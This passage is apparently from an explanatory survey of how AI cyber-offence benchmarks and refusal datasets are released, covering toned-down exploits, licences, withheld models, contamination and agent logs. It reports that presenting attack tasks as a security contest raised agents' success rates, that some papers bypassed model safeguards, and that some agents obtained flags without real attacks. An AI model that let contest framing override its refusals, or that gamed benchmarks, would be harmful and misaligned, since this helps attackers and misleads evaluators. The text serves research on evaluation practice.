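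The norms may not fit cases like AdvCLI, where many attacks don't exploit a software flaw, so there is nothing to patch. Its developers, Luo and colleagues, also found that presenting the tasks as a security contest raised the average success rate on technique-based tasks by 10.81 percentage points across eight pairings of an agent program and a model. For Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, the rate rose from 21.62% to 50%.

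A company can retrain a commercial model to resist a published attack, but people who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep using the old version. AdvCLI's ethics statement doesn't mention warning the companies. In Happe and Cito's audit, 17% of the papers deliberately bypassed a model's safeguards, and none of those reported telling the provider.

### Toned-down exploits

CVE-Factory (Luo and colleagues) reports making high-risk proofs of concept less dangerous, but its impact statement doesn't explain how or say how many were changed. Each task's test must still be able to detect the flaw, so builders can make an attack's effect harmless but must keep the part that triggers the flaw. Making the effect harmless may stop an unskilled person from copying the attack, but a skilled attacker would still learn how to reach the flaw.

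Toning down tasks also makes the published scores harder to check. Unless the builders identify the tasks they changed, outsiders can't tell whether the scores came from the original versions.

Some of ExploitGym's Linux kernel flaws came from a Google programme that supplies complete exploits. Wang and colleagues reduced these exploits to minimal triggers and removed exploitation details from the descriptions. This stops the benchmark from giving agents the answers, but it does little to keep the exploits from attackers because the sources are public. Wang and colleagues say that the lack of complete solutions for every task helps limit contamination.

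### What a licence can enforce

A research-only licence mostly affects people who intend to obey it. A university or a large company will probably respect the terms because it has lawyers and a reputation to protect. An anonymous attacker has no such reason to comply, and the publisher may never learn that the attacker used the data.

Licence violations can be hard to prove even against a known company, because a finished model contains no list of its training examples. The licence may also discourage legitimate defenders. A company that wants to train a repair tool for its customers could decide that its work doesn't count as research.

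Checking who gets access makes the terms somewhat easier to enforce. OpenCyberRange reviews each request for its PostExploitBench dataset by hand and asks applicants to use an institutional email address. Its terms forbid redistribution and any use of the data to train or improve models. Reviewing requests lets the publisher know who received the files and refuse later requests, but it can't recall a copy someone has already shared.

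The ban on training also covers refusal training. This makes sense for a test set, since training on the items would spoil the test. But the same terms would make a dataset such as MCP-FBAs useless for its main purpose.

### Withholding models when the data is open

Halloran withholds the safety-trained models because they contain detailed knowledge of the attack patterns. But anyone can read those patterns in the published dataset. The training also generally made the models more likely to refuse, so an attacker would do better with the original models, which are already public.

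Withholding the models also doesn't prevent others from making close copies. Halloran published the training code, and even the largest of the five models took less than a day to train on one graphics processor.

Withholding the trained models makes some of the results harder to check. RAG-Pref can run on the original models, so outsiders can test those results directly. But some models refused more often when Halloran combined RAG-Pref with preference training. To check the higher refusal rates, outsiders would have to train their own versions, which might behave differently.

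Withholding a model would offer more protection if the data were also private, or if the model had learned to carry out attacks. CVE-Factory released models that had become much better at repairing software and using a command line. Those skills could help an attacker more than a tendency to refuse would, although the models are now far behind the best commercial ones.

### What secrecy prevents outsiders from checking

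When builders publish only scores, outsiders have to trust that each task matches its source and has the right label. In CVE-Factory, for example, reviewers who examined the tasks rejected more than a third of the reported successes, and scores alone would not have revealed those errors.

Open data also lets readers resolve contradictions in a paper. Halloran describes 2,070 training examples, half of them harmful, but mentions 4,410 when comparing training times. Readers can check the figure by counting the published examples. They can also disagree with a label, such as the one on the Ambari request.

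*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) tested the reliability of existing public security benchmarks. It argues that unreliable scores are dangerous because organisations may rely on them when choosing or deploying a model. But it mostly reports overall results and leaves out unnecessary detail about individual questions, since a precise account of a benchmark's weaknesses could help developers game it.

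Restricting outside testers can also hide problems. *Autonomous Research Agents* cites Charnock and colleagues, who argue that testers with limited access to a model, or limited time, are more likely to miss dangerous behaviour. ExploitGym's main experiments have a related weakness. They required approval from OpenAI and Anthropic to run models without the usual safety filters, so researchers without that approval can't repeat them even if they have every task.

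No release policy fully resolves the conflict between checking for contamination and preventing it. Outsiders need the test items to check whether they overlap with training data, but publishing the items makes later models more likely to train on them.

If published refusal data is collected for training, it could affect a model's behaviour as well as its test scores. The labels that separate preferred from dispreferred answers work only in preference training, so a developer who used the files as ordinary text would train a model to predict the attacks as well as the refusals. About a thousand short attacks would probably have little effect on a large model's behaviour because they would be a tiny share of its training data, but they could still make its test scores unreliable.

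### Releasing part of the evidence

Some projects publish enough to support their claims and withhold what an attacker could use immediately. They differ in how much an outsider can still check.

*MobileCybench* (2026) tests agents on mobile apps. Its builders found 23 previously unreported flaws while developing it. They publish the test software, the 13 app environments and 495 checks for whether an attack worked. They also release five of the new flaws, all already public, each as a vulnerable and a repaired version of the app. They will add the others as fixes become available, but withhold the agents' exploits and logs. Outsiders can therefore run the benchmark on their own agents, but can't examine the original runs.

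*PLCBench* (2026) tests attacks on the controllers that run industrial machinery. Its planned release includes the result of every run, the grading rules, prompts without sensitive details, and edited timelines of representative runs. The timelines would help readers understand how the agents worked, but they are weaker evidence about the other runs because the researchers choose which runs are representative.

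*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) reveals less because it studies flaws that aren't public. The researchers publish anonymised outcomes but withhold the targets, exploit instructions, patches and full logs. Readers can repeat the calculations but can't check whether any particular success was genuine. There may be no safe way to release more when nobody outside the study knows about the flaws.

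The hardest choice is whether to publish agents' logs. Wang and colleagues warn that a skilled attacker could turn an agent's partial work into a complete exploit. CVE-GENIE publishes its logs partly so that others can train local models to rebuild vulnerabilities, and no company watches for misuse when a model runs on someone's own computer. But logs are also the best evidence of how an agent succeeded. Without them, Milner and colleagues could not have told which flags agents got through real attacks and which they got in other ways.
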